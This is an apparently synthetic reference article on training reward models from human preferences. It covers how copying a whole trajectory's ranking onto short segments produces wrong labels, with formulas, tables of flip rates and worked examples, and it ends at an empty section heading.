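# Passing trajectory-level human judgments down to short segments when training reward models

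## What does it mean to label a segment with its trajectory's ranking?

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent acts in an environment, receives a number called the reward after each step, and learns by trial and error to collect more of it. For many tasks nobody can write a good reward by hand, so researchers train a second program, the reward model, on human judgments of recorded behaviour and use its scores as the reward. These judgments often cover whole episodes, but the agent needs a score for each step. A common shortcut is to cut short segments from each episode and label each segment with the whole episode's judgment.

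Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019), in *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*, showed online workers pairs of Atari recordings and asked which one showed the better performance. Suppose both recordings show Breakout, where the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out bricks, and a worker picks recording A over recording B. We could then cut a 50-step clip from anywhere in each recording and add the two clips to the training data with the label "the clip from A is better", even though nobody has compared the clips themselves. If the clip from A shows the ball hitting no bricks while the clip from B shows it knocking out three, the label is wrong. How often this happens depends on how evenly good play is spread through an episode.

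### Trajectories, returns and the Bradley–Terry loss

A trajectory is the sequence of states, usually with the agent's actions, from the start to the end of one episode. A segment is a short contiguous piece of a trajectory. We divide each trajectory into K equal segments of L steps, so a 1,000-step episode cut into 50-step segments has K = 20 and L = 50. The return of a trajectory or segment is the sum of the true rewards along it. The true reward is the one the person has in mind, and nobody observes it. Many papers weight later rewards less by a discount factor, which the formulas here omit.

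A reward model $\hat r_\theta(s)$ is a function, nearly always a neural network with adjustable weights θ, that maps a state s to a number. Its predicted return for a trajectory or segment x is the sum of its outputs over all the states in x, $\hat R_\theta(x)=\sum_{s\in x}\hat r_\theta(s)$.

People who compare two recordings supply an order and no numbers, so training needs a rule that connects scores to choices. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, from the statistics of paired comparisons. It makes the probability of preferring A to B a logistic function of the difference between their scores:

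$$P(A \succ B)=\frac{\exp \hat R_\theta(A)}{\exp \hat R_\theta(A)+\exp \hat R_\theta(B)}=\frac{1}{1+\exp\left(-[\hat R_\theta(A)-\hat R_\theta(B)]\right)}$$

Equal scores give a probability of one half. A lead of 1 for A gives about 0.73, and a lead of 2 about 0.88. Chess ratings work on the same principle, with the gap between two players' Elo points giving the chance that one beats the other. When the person has chosen A, the training loss for that pair is

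$$\mathcal L(\theta)=-\log P(A \succ B)$$

The loss is about 0.13 if the model puts A ahead by 2, and about 2.13 if it puts A behind by 2. Training adjusts θ to reduce the average loss. The formula uses only the difference between the two recordings' total scores, so adding the same constant to every state's score doesn't change the loss as long as the recordings are equally long. The zero point of a learned reward is therefore arbitrary, and researchers commonly rescale the scores before training an agent on them.

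### Three uses of one verdict

The formula does not specify what A and B are. In a whole-trajectory loss, they are two complete episodes. The network scores every state and sums the scores into a predicted return for each episode, and the label constrains only those two returns. *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor, 2026) uses a version of this for ratings such as "bad", "neutral" and "good". The method takes one trajectory from each rating class, sums the predicted rewards along each, ranks the sums with a smooth approximation to sorting, and penalises the squared distance between those ranks and the human ratings. With a whole-trajectory loss, the label applies to exactly what the person judged, but it does not determine how the total divides among the steps. The network has to infer that from regularities across many episodes.

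The shortcut replaces episodes A and B with clips from them but keeps the judgment made about the full episodes. The clips then have an inherited label, which is a label that a segment or pair of segments has only because the whole trajectory or pair of trajectories has it. *Learning from Suboptimal Demonstration via Self-Supervised Reward Regression* (2020) includes the rule that if trajectory i ranks above trajectory j, then a snippet of i ranks above a snippet of j of the same length. The rule does not depend on what happens in either snippet. The paper also has a numerical version for episodes with a score, in which a snippet's target is the episode's score multiplied by the snippet's share of the episode's length. A 50-step clip from a 1,000-step episode with a score of 400 gets a target of 20, whether it comes from the best or worst part of the game.

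Another option is to treat each segment's share of the judgment as an unknown and estimate it. In *Non-Markovian Reward Modelling from Trajectory Labels via Interpretable Multiple Instance Learning*, Early, Bewley and colleagues (2022) trained networks on trajectories labelled only with a numerical return. Their network goes through the steps in order, carries a memory forward, and outputs a reward at each step. Training reduces the squared difference between the sum of these rewards and the labelled return. The network needs the memory because a step's value can depend on earlier steps. In one of their tasks, a treasure gives a reward only after the agent has fetched a key, and the agent's position does not reveal whether it has. Without the memory, the model is a plain sum of independent step scores, which Early and colleagues ran as a baseline. Inferring shares is therefore close to using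 a whole-trajectory loss. Both leave the shares open, and they differ in how well equipped the model is to estimate them.

### Asking about the clips themselves

Segments don't need to inherit a trajectory's ranking if people judge the segments directly. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues showed contractors two clips of an agent's behaviour, each one to two seconds long, and asked which was better. In the Atari games, a clip was 25 steps. The contractors could also answer that the clips were equally good or that they couldn't tell. Each answer took three to five seconds on average, and whole experiments took between 30 minutes and five hours of human time, with 700 answers for the simulated robots and 5,500 for the Atari games. They used the Bradley–Terry loss over rewards summed along each clip, except that they modelled a 10%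 chance that the person had answered at random, because people sometimes make mistakes even when the difference is obvious.

Under the written instructions, contractors were to choose the clip "in which better things happen", to judge only by events they could see, and to ignore how the agent had got into its situation, including whether it had more lives left or had reached a later level. An inherited label, by contrast, depends only on the rest of the episode.

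Christiano and colleagues also looked at how long a clip should be. Longer clips helped the reward model more per clip but less per frame. With very short clips, people spent most of their time working out what was going on. Beyond a certain length, the time per answer grew roughly linearly with clip length, and the researchers tried to pick the shortest length for which this held. Earlier researchers had asked for preferences over whole trajectories. Using short clips, Christiano and colleagues collected about a hundred times as many comparisons with less than ten times the human time.

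Later work gives similar reasons. *PAWS* (2026), a method for learning from compared segments, is based on the observation that human preferences are hard to elicit reliably over long trajectories. Assmus, Zhang and Ying (2026), in *SP3O*, give the example of driving, where a person would struggle to compare two hours-long recordings. They add that many short comparisons yield more information than a few long ones covering the same total length of footage. For example, comparing two 1,000-step episodes produces one answer, while the same footage cut into 50-step clips could produce twenty.

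Direct clip labels have their own flaws. Short clips of the game Q*bert can be confusing, which Christiano and colleagues suspected was why their agent never beat the first level with human feedback. People also may not judge a clip by adding up its rewards. Assmus and colleagues point to findings that human preferences also depend on the state in which a segment ends. A viewer will prefer a robot approaching its goal to one moving away, even if their average distance from the goal is the same, and a sum of rewards over the clip may miss that. A person's answer is therefore an imperfect measure of the clip's return, though it is still a judgment of the clip itself.

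### Why copy the label?

Often a judgment of the whole episode is the only one available, or by far the easiest to get. A game's final score doesn't show how well each minute was played, and neither does a mission's success or failure. Brown, Goo and Niekum (2019), in *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations*, ranked episodes without human judges. They added increasing amounts of random noise to an agent's behaviour and ranked the episodes with less noise higher. Sestini, Bergdahl and colleagues (2025), in *TROFI*, address the needs of video game developers, who may have large stores of recorded play without rewards. They rank a subset of the recordings, train a reward model on pairs of partial trajectories, and use the model to score the whole store.

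Copying an episode's ranking to its segments produces many more training examples. Brown and colleagues give this reason for T-REX, the best-known method to use the shortcut, and acknowledge that the resulting labels are noisy. Segments also reduce the computation per comparison. Comparing two 1,000-step episodes means running the network on 2,000 states to get one term of the loss, against 100 states for two 50-step segments. In *SPLASH!*, Crowley, Serlin and colleagues (2025) trained robot boats to play capture-the-flag. They kept the full episodes and reduced computation by dropping most of the time steps. They had two objections to segments. The score or success of an episode cannot necessarily be credited to a segment of it, and in a long task two segments may show different subtasks, such as one boat attacking and another defending, so ranking them makes little sense. They saw much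 less of a problem in tasks such as making a simulated robot run, where the same motion recurs constantly and a segment captures all of it.

Copying is also meant to make the model's scores meaningful over short stretches, which matters because an agent receives its reward step by step. A whole-trajectory loss constrains only the totals over full episodes, so a network can satisfy it with any step rewards whose totals put the episodes in the right order. A loss over 50-step clips constrains the total for each clip instead, but whether the resulting scores are right depends on the labels.

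The gain in examples is easy to overrate because a few ranked episodes yield so many pairs of segments. Twelve episodes form 12 × 11 / 2 = 66 pairs. If each episode has 1,000 steps and is divided into 20 separate 50-step segments, every pair of episodes yields 20 × 20 = 400 pairs of segments, or 26,400 in all. If segments can start at any step that leaves room for 50 steps, each episode has 951 starting points, and the total rises to nearly 60 million pairs. For most of their Atari games, Brown and colleagues drew 6,000 pairs of segments from 12 ranked episodes.

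People contribute no more information as these numbers grow. Twelve items can be ranked in 12!, or 479,001,600, different orders, so picking one order takes log₂(12!) ≈ 29 bits of information. The 66 pairs are partly redundant, because the eleven comparisons between neighbours in the ranking determine the other 55. Spread over 6,000 segment pairs, 29 bits come to about one bit for every 200 labels. If people judge each of the 66 pairs separately, and not always consistently, their answers can hold more than 29 bits but never more than 66, since, as Kharyal and colleagues note, a choice between two options conveys a single bit. The 5,500 answers that contractors gave about Atari clips in 2017 could hold up to thousands of bits, even allowing for ties and mistakes. Cutting adds no new footage either, since the clips only regroup states that were already in the full episodes.

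### Bags and instances

Researchers in other fields met the same problem earlier, under different names. In multiple-instance learning, the training data come in groups, called bags, and each bag has a label but the instances in it do not. The survey *Multiple Instance Learning* (Carbonneau, Cheplygina and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of testing molecules as drugs. A molecule (the bag) can fold into many shapes (the instances), of which perhaps only some have the desired effect. A laboratory can observe the effect of the molecule but not of a single shape.

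How a bag's label relates to its instances depends on what we assume. Under what the survey calls the standard assumption, a bag is positive if it contains at least one positive instance and negative if it contains none. Under collective assumptions, several instances jointly decide the label. For example, a photograph of a road shows a traffic jam if it contains many cars, but not if it contains only one.

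A trajectory fits this scheme well. Early and colleagues treat the trajectory as an ordered bag and its steps as instances with unobserved rewards. The instances can also be segments. The collective assumption is the natural one for a return, because a return is a sum, though a verdict like "the robot fell over at some point" would follow the standard assumption. Rankings complicate this because the label belongs to a pair of bags.

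The survey also distinguishes predicting the labels of bags from predicting the labels of instances. Carbonneau and colleagues report that the best method for bags is rarely the best for instances. They illustrate the reason with two decision boundaries through the same data that both classify every bag correctly, though only one classifies every instance correctly. Similarly, a reward model can rank every pair of episodes correctly and still misjudge the segments inside them, and the agent will be learning from those segments.

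## When is an inherited label wrong, and what pattern do the errors follow?

An inherited label is wrong when it ranks two segments in the opposite of their true order. For complete episodes, the true order is the order of their returns, but for segments it can be defined in more than one way, and different definitions can rank the same two segments differently.

### What would the correct label be?

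Preferences between segments are usually assumed to depend on each segment's return, which papers on human preferences call the partial return. Any method that sums rewards along a segment and puts the sum into the Bradley–Terry formula makes this assumption. In *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) instead proposed regret, which measures how far a segment falls short of optimal behaviour.

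Their simplest example is an agent on a grid that loses 1 point per step until it reaches a goal. One two-step segment heads straight for the goal and another heads straight away from it. Both have a return of −2, so by return they tie, though most people would call the first one better. To compute regret, let $V^*(s)$ be the optimal value of a state, meaning the highest return the agent could still collect from there to the end of the episode. In a task without randomness, a segment σ that starts in state $s_0$, ends in state $s_L$ and has return $R(\sigma)$ has the regret

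$$\text{regret}(\sigma)=V^*(s_0)-\left[R(\sigma)+V^*(s_L)\right]$$

A segment's regret is the best return available from its start, minus the sum of what the agent collected during the segment and the most it can still collect afterward. Suppose two segments each start 10 steps from the goal and last two steps, with a reward of −1 per step. The best return from the start is −10. The first segment ends 8 steps from the goal, so the agent has collected −2 and can still collect −8, for a total of −10 and a regret of 0. The second ends 12 steps away, for a total of −14 and a regret of 4. In tasks with random outcomes, Knox and colleagues compare the expected return of each action with that of the best action, so bad luck doesn't add to the regret.

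Return and regret can also rank a pair of clips in opposite orders. In another of their examples, one clip shows a car speeding towards a brick wall and ends just before the crash. The other shows a car avoiding such a crash but getting scraped. The scrape lowers the second clip's return, while the crash falls outside the first clip, so the first has the higher return even though the second has the lower regret.

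For complete episodes this conflict largely disappears. If we add up the regrets of all the segments in an episode, the values at the joins cancel, leaving the optimal value of the starting state minus the episode's return. If the task has no randomness, two finished episodes from the same starting state therefore rank the same by return and by regret, so we can't learn from a person's ranking of whole episodes which measure to apply to the clips. For example, two episodes on the grid might start 20 steps from the goal, with one reaching it in 20 steps and the other in 40. Every ten-step clip from either episode has a return of −10, so by return none of the inherited labels is right or wrong. By regret, the slower episode wastes 20 points across its clips, and many of the labels are correct.

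*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) simulated human labels by comparing full trajectories rather than segments. Ranking segments by return would have produced labels that don't match human judgments, and calculating regret would have taken too much compute in the paper's realistic tasks. The researchers accepted that using full trajectories would make it harder for the reward model to learn which steps deserved credit.

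Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) consider another candidate in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, the change in expected return over a segment. It equals negative regret when nothing is random, but it rewards luck. A winning lottery ticket improves the agent's prospects even if buying it was a poor decision. The preference model in *SP3O* lies between return and regret. Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025) argue in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* that people judge actions by what they believe the agent can do. For example, a short road along a cliff is the better choice for a perfect driver but not for one who sometimes slips. In their human study, changing people's beliefs about the agent significantly changed their preferences.

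The question people are asked also matters. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues found that people followed either return or regret closely when they saw the computed values on screen or had been trained in the rule. Rewording the question helped only for some rules in some settings, and for one of the rules, training people in one domain had no effect when they were tested in another. Christiano and colleagues told their contractors to judge only visible events, which points towards return. Asking which clip does more for the final goal would point towards regret. Anyone counting wrong labels must first say whether they are judging them by return or regret.

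### Return against regret: theorems and human answers

Knox and colleagues compared the two measures in theory by asking how much a labeller's answers would reveal. They considered a labeller who follows one rule exactly and compares every possible pair of segments of a given length infinitely many times. They call the rule identifiable if every reward function that best fits those answers has the same optimal behaviour as the true one. They proved that regret is identifiable. Optimal segments have zero regret and all others have more, so the optimal segments rank highest, and their actions are the optimal actions for each state.

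Return fails this test in at least three situations. Suppose an agent can take a safe action worth 0 or a gamble that pays either a prize or −10 with equal chances. A labeller who always picks the higher return ranks winning above safety and safety above losing whether the prize is 9 or 11, even though the gamble is worth taking only if the prize is 11. Return also fails when episodes can end at different times. Adding 2 to every step's reward leaves all comparisons between equally long clips unchanged, but it turns the grid's penalty of −1 per step into a bonus of +1, so the agent does best by never reaching the goal. With one-step segments, return also gives no information about how strongly to discount later rewards.

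These theorems describe ideal labellers with unlimited patience. Knox and colleagues tested whether real people judge by regret, using a delivery game on a 10 × 10 grid. Reaching the destination earned 50 points, hitting a sheep lost 50, and road surfaces, coins and roadblocks added or subtracted a point or two per step. Online workers learned the rules by playing, with the points presented as dollars, and then each compared 40 to 50 pairs of short segments. After removing people who had misunderstood the task, the researchers had 1,812 answers from 50 people.

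A model that gives every answer a probability of one half has a loss of 0.69 on these data. The return model had a loss of 0.62 and the regret model 0.57, which means they gave the answers people chose a typical probability of about 54% and 57%, respectively. The regret model fit better, but people followed neither rule closely, at least on these pairs. Among pairs with the same difference in return, people were more likely to prefer the segment that improved the agent's position more. This is good evidence that return alone doesn't fully explain people's preferences.

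When Knox and colleagues split the answers into small sets of roughly 18 to 90, the regret model also led to near-optimal driving more often than the return model. With larger sets, both models always led to near-optimal driving. These results include a second batch of comparisons that the researchers collected specifically to improve the return model. Without that batch, the return model led to worse driving than choosing actions at random.

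Labels that look wrong by the standard of return can still train a good agent. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) examines the case where people's preferences follow regret but the algorithm assumes they follow return. It shows that the network then learns an approximation of the optimal advantage, which is zero for the best action in each state and negative for the rest. Using the exact advantage as the reward leaves the optimal behaviour unchanged, but errors in the approximation can cause trouble, especially if they let the agent gain reward by going round in circles.

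### When most labels contradict the reward

Yang, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences*, checked human preferences against the environment's own reward in two datasets from Adroit, a set of tasks for a simulated robot hand. In both, the hand has to turn a pen to a target position. The human answers contradicted the reward in 60% of cases in the dataset of human demonstrations, and in 55% in the dataset that includes recordings of a program trained to imitate those demonstrations. How many of these answers count as wrong depends heavily on whether the reward is taken as the standard.

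People compared these 100-step segments directly, so the figures don't measure how often inherited labels flip. They do show how badly two plausible standards can disagree even when a person has watched the clip. Yang and colleagues call the annotations exceptionally noisy and consider annotation quality the main limit on their method's performance on the pen task. This reading assumes that the reward is correct and that the people were mistaken.

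Carelessness is a poor explanation for a rate of 60%, though, because random answers would contradict the reward only half the time, and any skill would lower that rate. A rate above half means either that people systematically favoured clips with less reward or that the excess is chance. Each dataset has only 100 pairs, so the margin of error is about ten percentage points either way. The 55% is therefore consistent with random answers, and the 60% is borderline. The clearest finding is that the answers had little to do with the summed reward.

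Human labels could disagree with summed rewards in the pen tasks because the rewards are sparse, so a clip can show real progress and earn nothing. The Adroit labels were released with *Preference Transformer* (2023). Kim, Park and colleagues, who knew the tasks well, labelled the clips for that paper's experiments themselves, and their answers also often differed from those of a scripted labeller that summed the reward. In a maze task, for example, they considered which way the robot was heading, which the script ignored. Some labelling instructions even required disagreement. *Hindsight Preference Learning for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes the guidelines for a one-legged hopping robot from the same collection, under which a clip with an unstable landing rates lower even if the robot travelled further.

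The training results suggest, though not conclusively, that the pen labels contain useful information that the task's reward doesn't capture. If the labels were 60% wrong in every relevant sense, a reward learned from them should favour the wrong behaviour. Yet Yang and colleagues' method scored 70 and 89 on the two pen datasets, while one competing method trained on the same labels scored 4.5 and 14.4. By contrast, when they reversed labels at random in a task with a simulated four-legged robot, performance fell as the share of reversed labels approached one half. However, their method on the pen task also included a component that imitates the recorded behaviour, which could produce decent scores even with poor labels.

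An error rate for inherited labels should come with the standard used to judge them, because a segment label can contradict the environment's reward but match the label a person would have given, or the reverse.

### How often does a segment disagree with its trajectory?

Once we fix a standard for comparing segments, the chance that two segments rank differently from their trajectories depends on how many segments each trajectory has and how steady the difference in quality is. The calculation below is original to this reference.

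Take trajectories A and B, each with K segments, and let $d_k$ be the true quality of A's k-th segment minus that of B's. Quality can mean return, or regret with the sign reversed, since both add up over segments. The whole-trajectory difference is $D=d_1+\dots+d_K$. Each $d_k$ has two parts:

$$d_k=m+e_k$$

The part m is the same throughout the trajectory, for instance because a more skilled player produced A, while $e_k$ varies independently from segment to segment. Both are normally distributed around zero. If $d_k$ has variance σ², then m has variance ρσ² and $e_k$ has variance (1 − ρ)σ², where ρ is the persistent quality share. A leads by the same amount in every segment when ρ = 1, and a lead in one segment gives no information about the next when ρ = 0. Because ρ equals the correlation between the differences in two separate segments, researchers can measure it in any task where they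 know the true reward.

We need the correlation r between one segment's difference and the total. The segment contributes to the total through its own $e_k$ once and through the shared m K times, so

$$\mathrm{Cov}(d_k,D)=\sigma^2\,[K\rho+(1-\rho)],\qquad \mathrm{Var}(D)=K\sigma^2\,[K\rho+(1-\rho)]$$

Dividing the covariance by the two standard deviations gives

$$r=\sqrt{\rho+\frac{1-\rho}{K}}$$

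Two normal variables with mean zero and correlation r have the same sign with probability 1/2 + arcsin(r)/π, a standard result. The inherited label is therefore correct with probability

$$P(\text{agree})=\frac12+\frac1\pi\arcsin\sqrt{\rho+\frac{1-\rho}{K}}$$

and the flip rate η is 1 minus this. The table gives the percentage of correct labels.

| Segments per trajectory | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.1 | ρ = 0.25 | ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 0.75 |
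|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| K = 4 | 66.7 | 69.3 | 73.0 | 79.0 | 85.7 |
| K = 10 | 60.2 | 64.4 | 69.3 | 76.6 | 84.3 |
| K = 20 | 57.2 | 62.4 | 68.0 | 75.8 | 83.8 |
| K very large | 50.0 | 60.2 | 66.7 | 75.0 | 83.3 |

With no persistent quality, each of 20 segments contributes little to the total, and 57.2% of labels are correct, compared with 50% for guessing. A modest persistent share of ρ = 0.25 raises this to 68.0%. Persistence also limits how much accuracy falls when trajectories are cut into more segments. At ρ = 0.25, going from 4 segments to 20 lowers accuracy by five percentage points, and even infinitely many segments would lower it only a little further. In practice, shortening the segments may also change ρ, because the quality of a very short segment depends more on momentary variation.

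The same formula holds for clips from different points in the two episodes, as long as quality has no trend over time. ρ should be high for the running robots that Crowley and colleagues thought suitable for segments, and lower for their capture-the-flag boats. If the resemblance between segments fades with distance, segments from the middle of an episode will agree with the total more often than those from either end. If success in one part of an episode leaves fewer chances for success later, for example because a level has only ten coins, differences can be negatively correlated, and agreement then falls below the values in the column for ρ = 0.

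#### Larger gaps, fewer flips

These are averages over all pairs of trajectories, and close contests pull them down. If A leads B by z standard deviations of D, the chance of a flip is

$$P(\text{flip}\mid z)=\Phi\!\left(-\,z\,\frac{r}{\sqrt{1-r^2}}\right)$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With K = 20 and ρ = 0.25, this is 37.5% for a lead of half a standard deviation, 26.3% for one and 10.2% for two. Comparing the best and worst episodes in a ranking thus gives cleaner segment labels than comparing neighbours. Without persistence the gain is small: at ρ = 0 the three figures are 45.4%, 40.9% and 32.3%.

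Because the normal distribution is symmetric, the formula also works if z is the gap between the two segments, measured in standard deviations of that gap. So at ρ = 0, about a third of the labels are wrong even when the segments are two standard deviations apart, a difference a viewer would easily see. People who watch the segments mostly err on close calls, but inherited labels can also be wrong about clear cases because nobody compared the segments directly.

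#### Adding the annotator's mistakes

People also misjudge whole trajectories. Suppose they do so with probability ε, whatever the segments look like. A segment label is then wrong if the person was right and the segment disagrees with the total, or if the person was wrong and the segment agrees with it. The combined flip rate is

$$\eta'=\eta(1-\varepsilon)+(1-\eta)\varepsilon=\eta+\varepsilon(1-2\eta)$$

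For K = 20 and ρ = 0.25, a 10% annotator error rate raises the flip rate from 32.0% to 35.6%. At ρ = 0, the flip rate rises only from 42.8% to 44.3% because the inherited labels are already close to random. The real increases are likely to be smaller, since people make most of their mistakes when two episodes are almost equally good, and the inherited labels for those pairs are close to random anyway.

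### Where the errors fall

A flip rate measures how many labels are wrong, but not where the errors occur. The simplest assumption is that every label is equally likely to be flipped, regardless of the other labels and of what the clips contain. The usual simulated labellers use a slightly more complex model of error. For example, *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (2026) adapts four kinds of imperfect answer from an earlier benchmark called B-Pref: random mistakes, choices that are more erratic when the scores are close, refusals to answer, and declarations of a tie. Errors from inherited labels differ from random mistakes in several ways.

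#### Pairs with no true order

In many segment pairs, neither segment is better. Suppose trajectories A and B have 20 segments each, and A scores a point in four of them while B scores in two. Of the 400 possible pairs, 72 (4 × 18) have a point only in A's segment, and 32 (2 × 16) have a point only in B's. In the other 296, both segments contain a point or neither does. The inherited label favors A, so it is right in 18% of the pairs and reversed in 8%, while the remaining 74% have no correct order. A low flip rate therefore doesn't mean that most labels are correct.

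A person could have answered "equal" to those 296 pairs, but copying the label gives every pair a winner. Yang and colleagues' scripted labeller declares a tie when two returns are nearly the same, but they had to switch this rule off for a maze task with very rare rewards because almost all pairs would have tied. The number of ties again depends on the standard used to compare clips. Two clips in which no point is scored tie by return, but one may have less regret because it shows the agent getting into position to score.

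#### Errors tied to what a clip shows

*Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Kethireddy and Das, 2026) describes labelling errors with a function N that gives the probability of a reversed label for each pair. The errors are uniform if N is constant and feature-dependent if N varies with the content of the clips. The paper's versions of feature-dependent noise include errors that become more likely as two clips look more alike, errors linked to large forces in a robot's joints, and errors confined to pairs that the reward model scores as nearly equal.

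Inheritance produces feature-dependent noise when a type of behaviour is common in good episodes for reasons other than its own merit. For example, if delivery robots that recharge before a long route finish more deliveries, their episodes rank higher, and the inherited labels prefer clips of a robot standing at a charger to clips of a robot delivering parcels. Judged by return, those labels are wrong in the same direction each time. Random reversals would tend to offset one another in a large dataset, but these errors may not. Judged by regret, recharging could well be the correct choice, so some of the apparent errors would vanish.

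Li and colleagues tested structured label errors on simulated walking and running robots, reversing 10% to 40% of the labels. In some settings, these errors badly hurt RIME, a leading method for filtering out noisy labels. Methods with no filter did better than RIME in most settings. But on the two-legged walker, RIME coped better with reversals that depended on joint forces than with uniform noise, so structured errors are not always harder to catch. The reversals came from artificial rules applied to judgments of clips, so the effects may differ in size for inherited labels. Still, the results are a reason to be cautious about cleaning inherited labels with a filter designed for random mistakes.

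#### Early clips against late ones

Many tasks have stages. In the robot task window-open, the arm has to reach and grasp a handle before it can pull. In *STAIR*, Luan, Mu and colleagues (2025) showed people 20-step clips from expert recordings of this task and asked which was more useful for achieving the goal. People clearly preferred clips that started later, even though the same expert produced them all. States also differ a great deal between stages. A classifier trained on expert recordings of robot-arm tasks identified, with 81% accuracy, the time step at which a single state occurred.

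If late clips are worth more, comparing an early clip from the better episode with a late clip from the worse one will often give a wrong inherited label. In the calculation above, a trend over time adds variance to the segment differences but cancels out of the total, since both trajectories have all the stages. If the trend adds as much variance as everything else combined, the correlation r shrinks by a factor of √2. With K = 20 and ρ = 0.25, the share of correct labels then falls from 68.0% to about 62.4%. Cutting both clips from the same point in their episodes removes this error when both agents work at the same speed. If the better agent is faster, its clip will tend to come from a later stage, which makes the inherited label more likely to be right.

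Luan and colleagues worked with clips that people compare directly, and they chose pairs from the same stage. They reasoned that a comparison across stages mostly shows which stage people value more and gives little information about how to act within one. An inherited label for clips from different stages has the same problem, and it doesn't even show which stage people value more, because they judged whole trajectories rather than the clips.

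#### One event decides everything

Some episodes win because of a single moment. For example, if one of A's 20 segments earns 50 points and the other 19 earn nothing, while each of B's 20 segments earns 1 point, A wins by 50 to 20. Only the 20 pairs that include A's 50-point segment inherit the correct label, and the other 380, or 95%, are reversed. The normal model is unreliable when rare events dominate the score, because its flip rate never exceeds one half.

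The errors here are also one-sided, since all of them are ordinary clips from the winning episode that received too good a label. When the decisive event is a failure, the errors are ordinary clips from the losing episode that received too bad a label. Suppose a robot walks equally well in episodes A and B until it falls over in the last segment of B. A's clips and the clip of the fall deserve their labels, but B's 19 clips of competent walking are wrongly labeled worse than A's. The judgment of B follows the standard assumption of multiple-instance learning, under which one fall is enough to mark the whole episode as bad.

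#### Errors that arrive together

A mistake in comparing two clips directly affects one label, but a mistake in comparing two trajectories affects the labels of all 400 segment pairs cut from them. Misplacing an episode in a ranking affects even more labels. If someone ranks the best of twelve episodes last, all 11 comparisons that involve it are wrong, so 4,400 of the 26,400 possible segment labels come from a mistaken comparison. Some of these labels will still be right, because the better segment came from the worse episode. At a flip rate of 32%, about 3,000 of the 4,400 would be wrong.

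Flips come in groups even if every ranking is correct. One poor segment in A appears in 20 pairs, one with each segment of B, and tends to be the worse clip in most of them. If the dataset also pairs A with ten other episodes that rank below it, the same segment appears in 200 more comparisons and is labeled the better clip in each.

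## What does a reward model trained on inherited labels learn?

Clips that look alike inherit contradictory labels when they come from both good and bad episodes, but a reward model has to give them all the same score. If the labels are numbers and training minimises the squared error, that score will be the average of the clips' labels.

### One score from many labels

Suppose we know the return R of every episode and label each of its K segments with an equal share, R/K. For any segment x, the score with the smallest average squared distance from its labels is their mean. Given unlimited data and a network flexible enough to score every segment separately, training therefore ends at

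$$f^*(x)=\mathbb E\left[\frac{R}{K}\;\middle|\;x\text{ occurs in the episode}\right]$$

The model learns the average label of the episodes in which the segment occurs. The return R is the segment's own reward r(x) plus the rewards of the other K − 1 segments. If segments are independent, those others earn the same on average whatever x is. With μ for the mean reward of a segment,

$$f^*(x)=\frac{r(x)}{K}+\frac{K-1}{K}\,\mu$$

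For example, suppose a trajectory has K = 20 clips and the average clip earns μ = 2 points. A clip that earns 10 points gets a score of (10 + 19 × 2)/20 = 2.4 on average, and a clip that earns nothing gets 1.9. The order is right, but the 10-point gap has shrunk to 0.5, an effect called attenuation. Copying the whole return to each clip, instead of a share, multiplies every score by K and leaves their relative spacing unchanged.

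Attenuation does little harm by itself, because the scale of a learned reward is arbitrary. The constant can do more harm, because a clip in which the agent achieves nothing still scores 1.9. This gives the agent a reason to prolong the episode, as the 2 points added to every step did in the grid task. Subtracting a constant from the scores fixes this if someone chooses the right one.

Segments of real episodes are rarely independent, because a good player tends to play well throughout. Under the previous section's normal model, the factor 1/K becomes ρ + (1 − ρ)/K, where ρ is the persistent quality share, provided that a clip reveals nothing about the rest of the episode beyond what its own reward does. With K = 20 and ρ = 0.25, a gap of 10 points shrinks to 2.9 instead of 0.5, so persistent quality makes copied labels more informative. Problems arise when a clip reveals something about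 the rest of the episode that is unrelated to the clip's own reward.

### Ten episodes in which copying fails

Suppose event A earns 1 point and event B earns nothing. We have ten recorded episodes of 20 segments each, and each event fills one segment when it occurs.

| Episodes | Event A | Event B | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | yes | yes | 1 |
| 4 | no | no | 0 |
| 1 | yes | no | 1 |
| 1 | no | yes | 0 |

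If every segment is labeled with the full return of its episode, event A gets a score of 1 because all five episodes it occurs in have a return of 1. Event B gets 0.8 because four of its five episodes have a return of 1. The 190 segments that show neither event get 0.48 because 91 of them come from episodes with a return of 1. A whole-trajectory loss is instead minimized by segment scores that add up to each episode's return. The only scores that do this for all ten episodes are 1 for A, 0 for B and 0 for everything else.

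The copied labels measure a marginal association, which is how the return varies with B when everything else in the episode is ignored. The return averages 0.8 in episodes with B and 0.2 in episodes without it. The whole-trajectory fit measures a joint association, which is how the return changes with B when A stays the same. The return is 1 in all five episodes with A and 0 in all five without A, whether or not B is present. A model that sees one segment at a time can't make this comparison because A and B are in different segments.

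The whole-trajectory fit can distinguish A's effect from B's only because A and B differ in two episodes. Without those episodes, it could assign the point to A, to B or half to each, and fit the data equally well. Even with them, A and B overlap enough that, if the returns contained random errors, the standard error of B's estimated effect would be 25% larger than if we ignored A.

In this example A still scores higher than B, so an agent that can do either at any moment will choose A. But suppose A takes two segments of preparation, while B is always available. Under the copied scores, a policy (the agent's rule for choosing actions) that pursues A collects (0.48 + 0.48 + 1)/3 ≈ 0.65 per segment, while one that repeats B collects 0.8. Under the whole-trajectory scores, pursuing A earns a third of a point per segment and repeating B earns nothing.

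If the researchers keep labelling new episodes, the agent's behaviour can correct the mistake. Ten more episodes that each show B once and never show A would lower B's score to 4/15, or 0.27, and an uneventful segment's score to 0.24, leaving B with almost no advantage. A reward model trained once on a fixed set of recordings isn't corrected this way.

As with the delivery robots that recharge, whether 0.8 is a mistake also depends on whether B helps cause A or only occurs alongside it, and the copied labels are the same in both cases.

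### Why the loss favours equal scores

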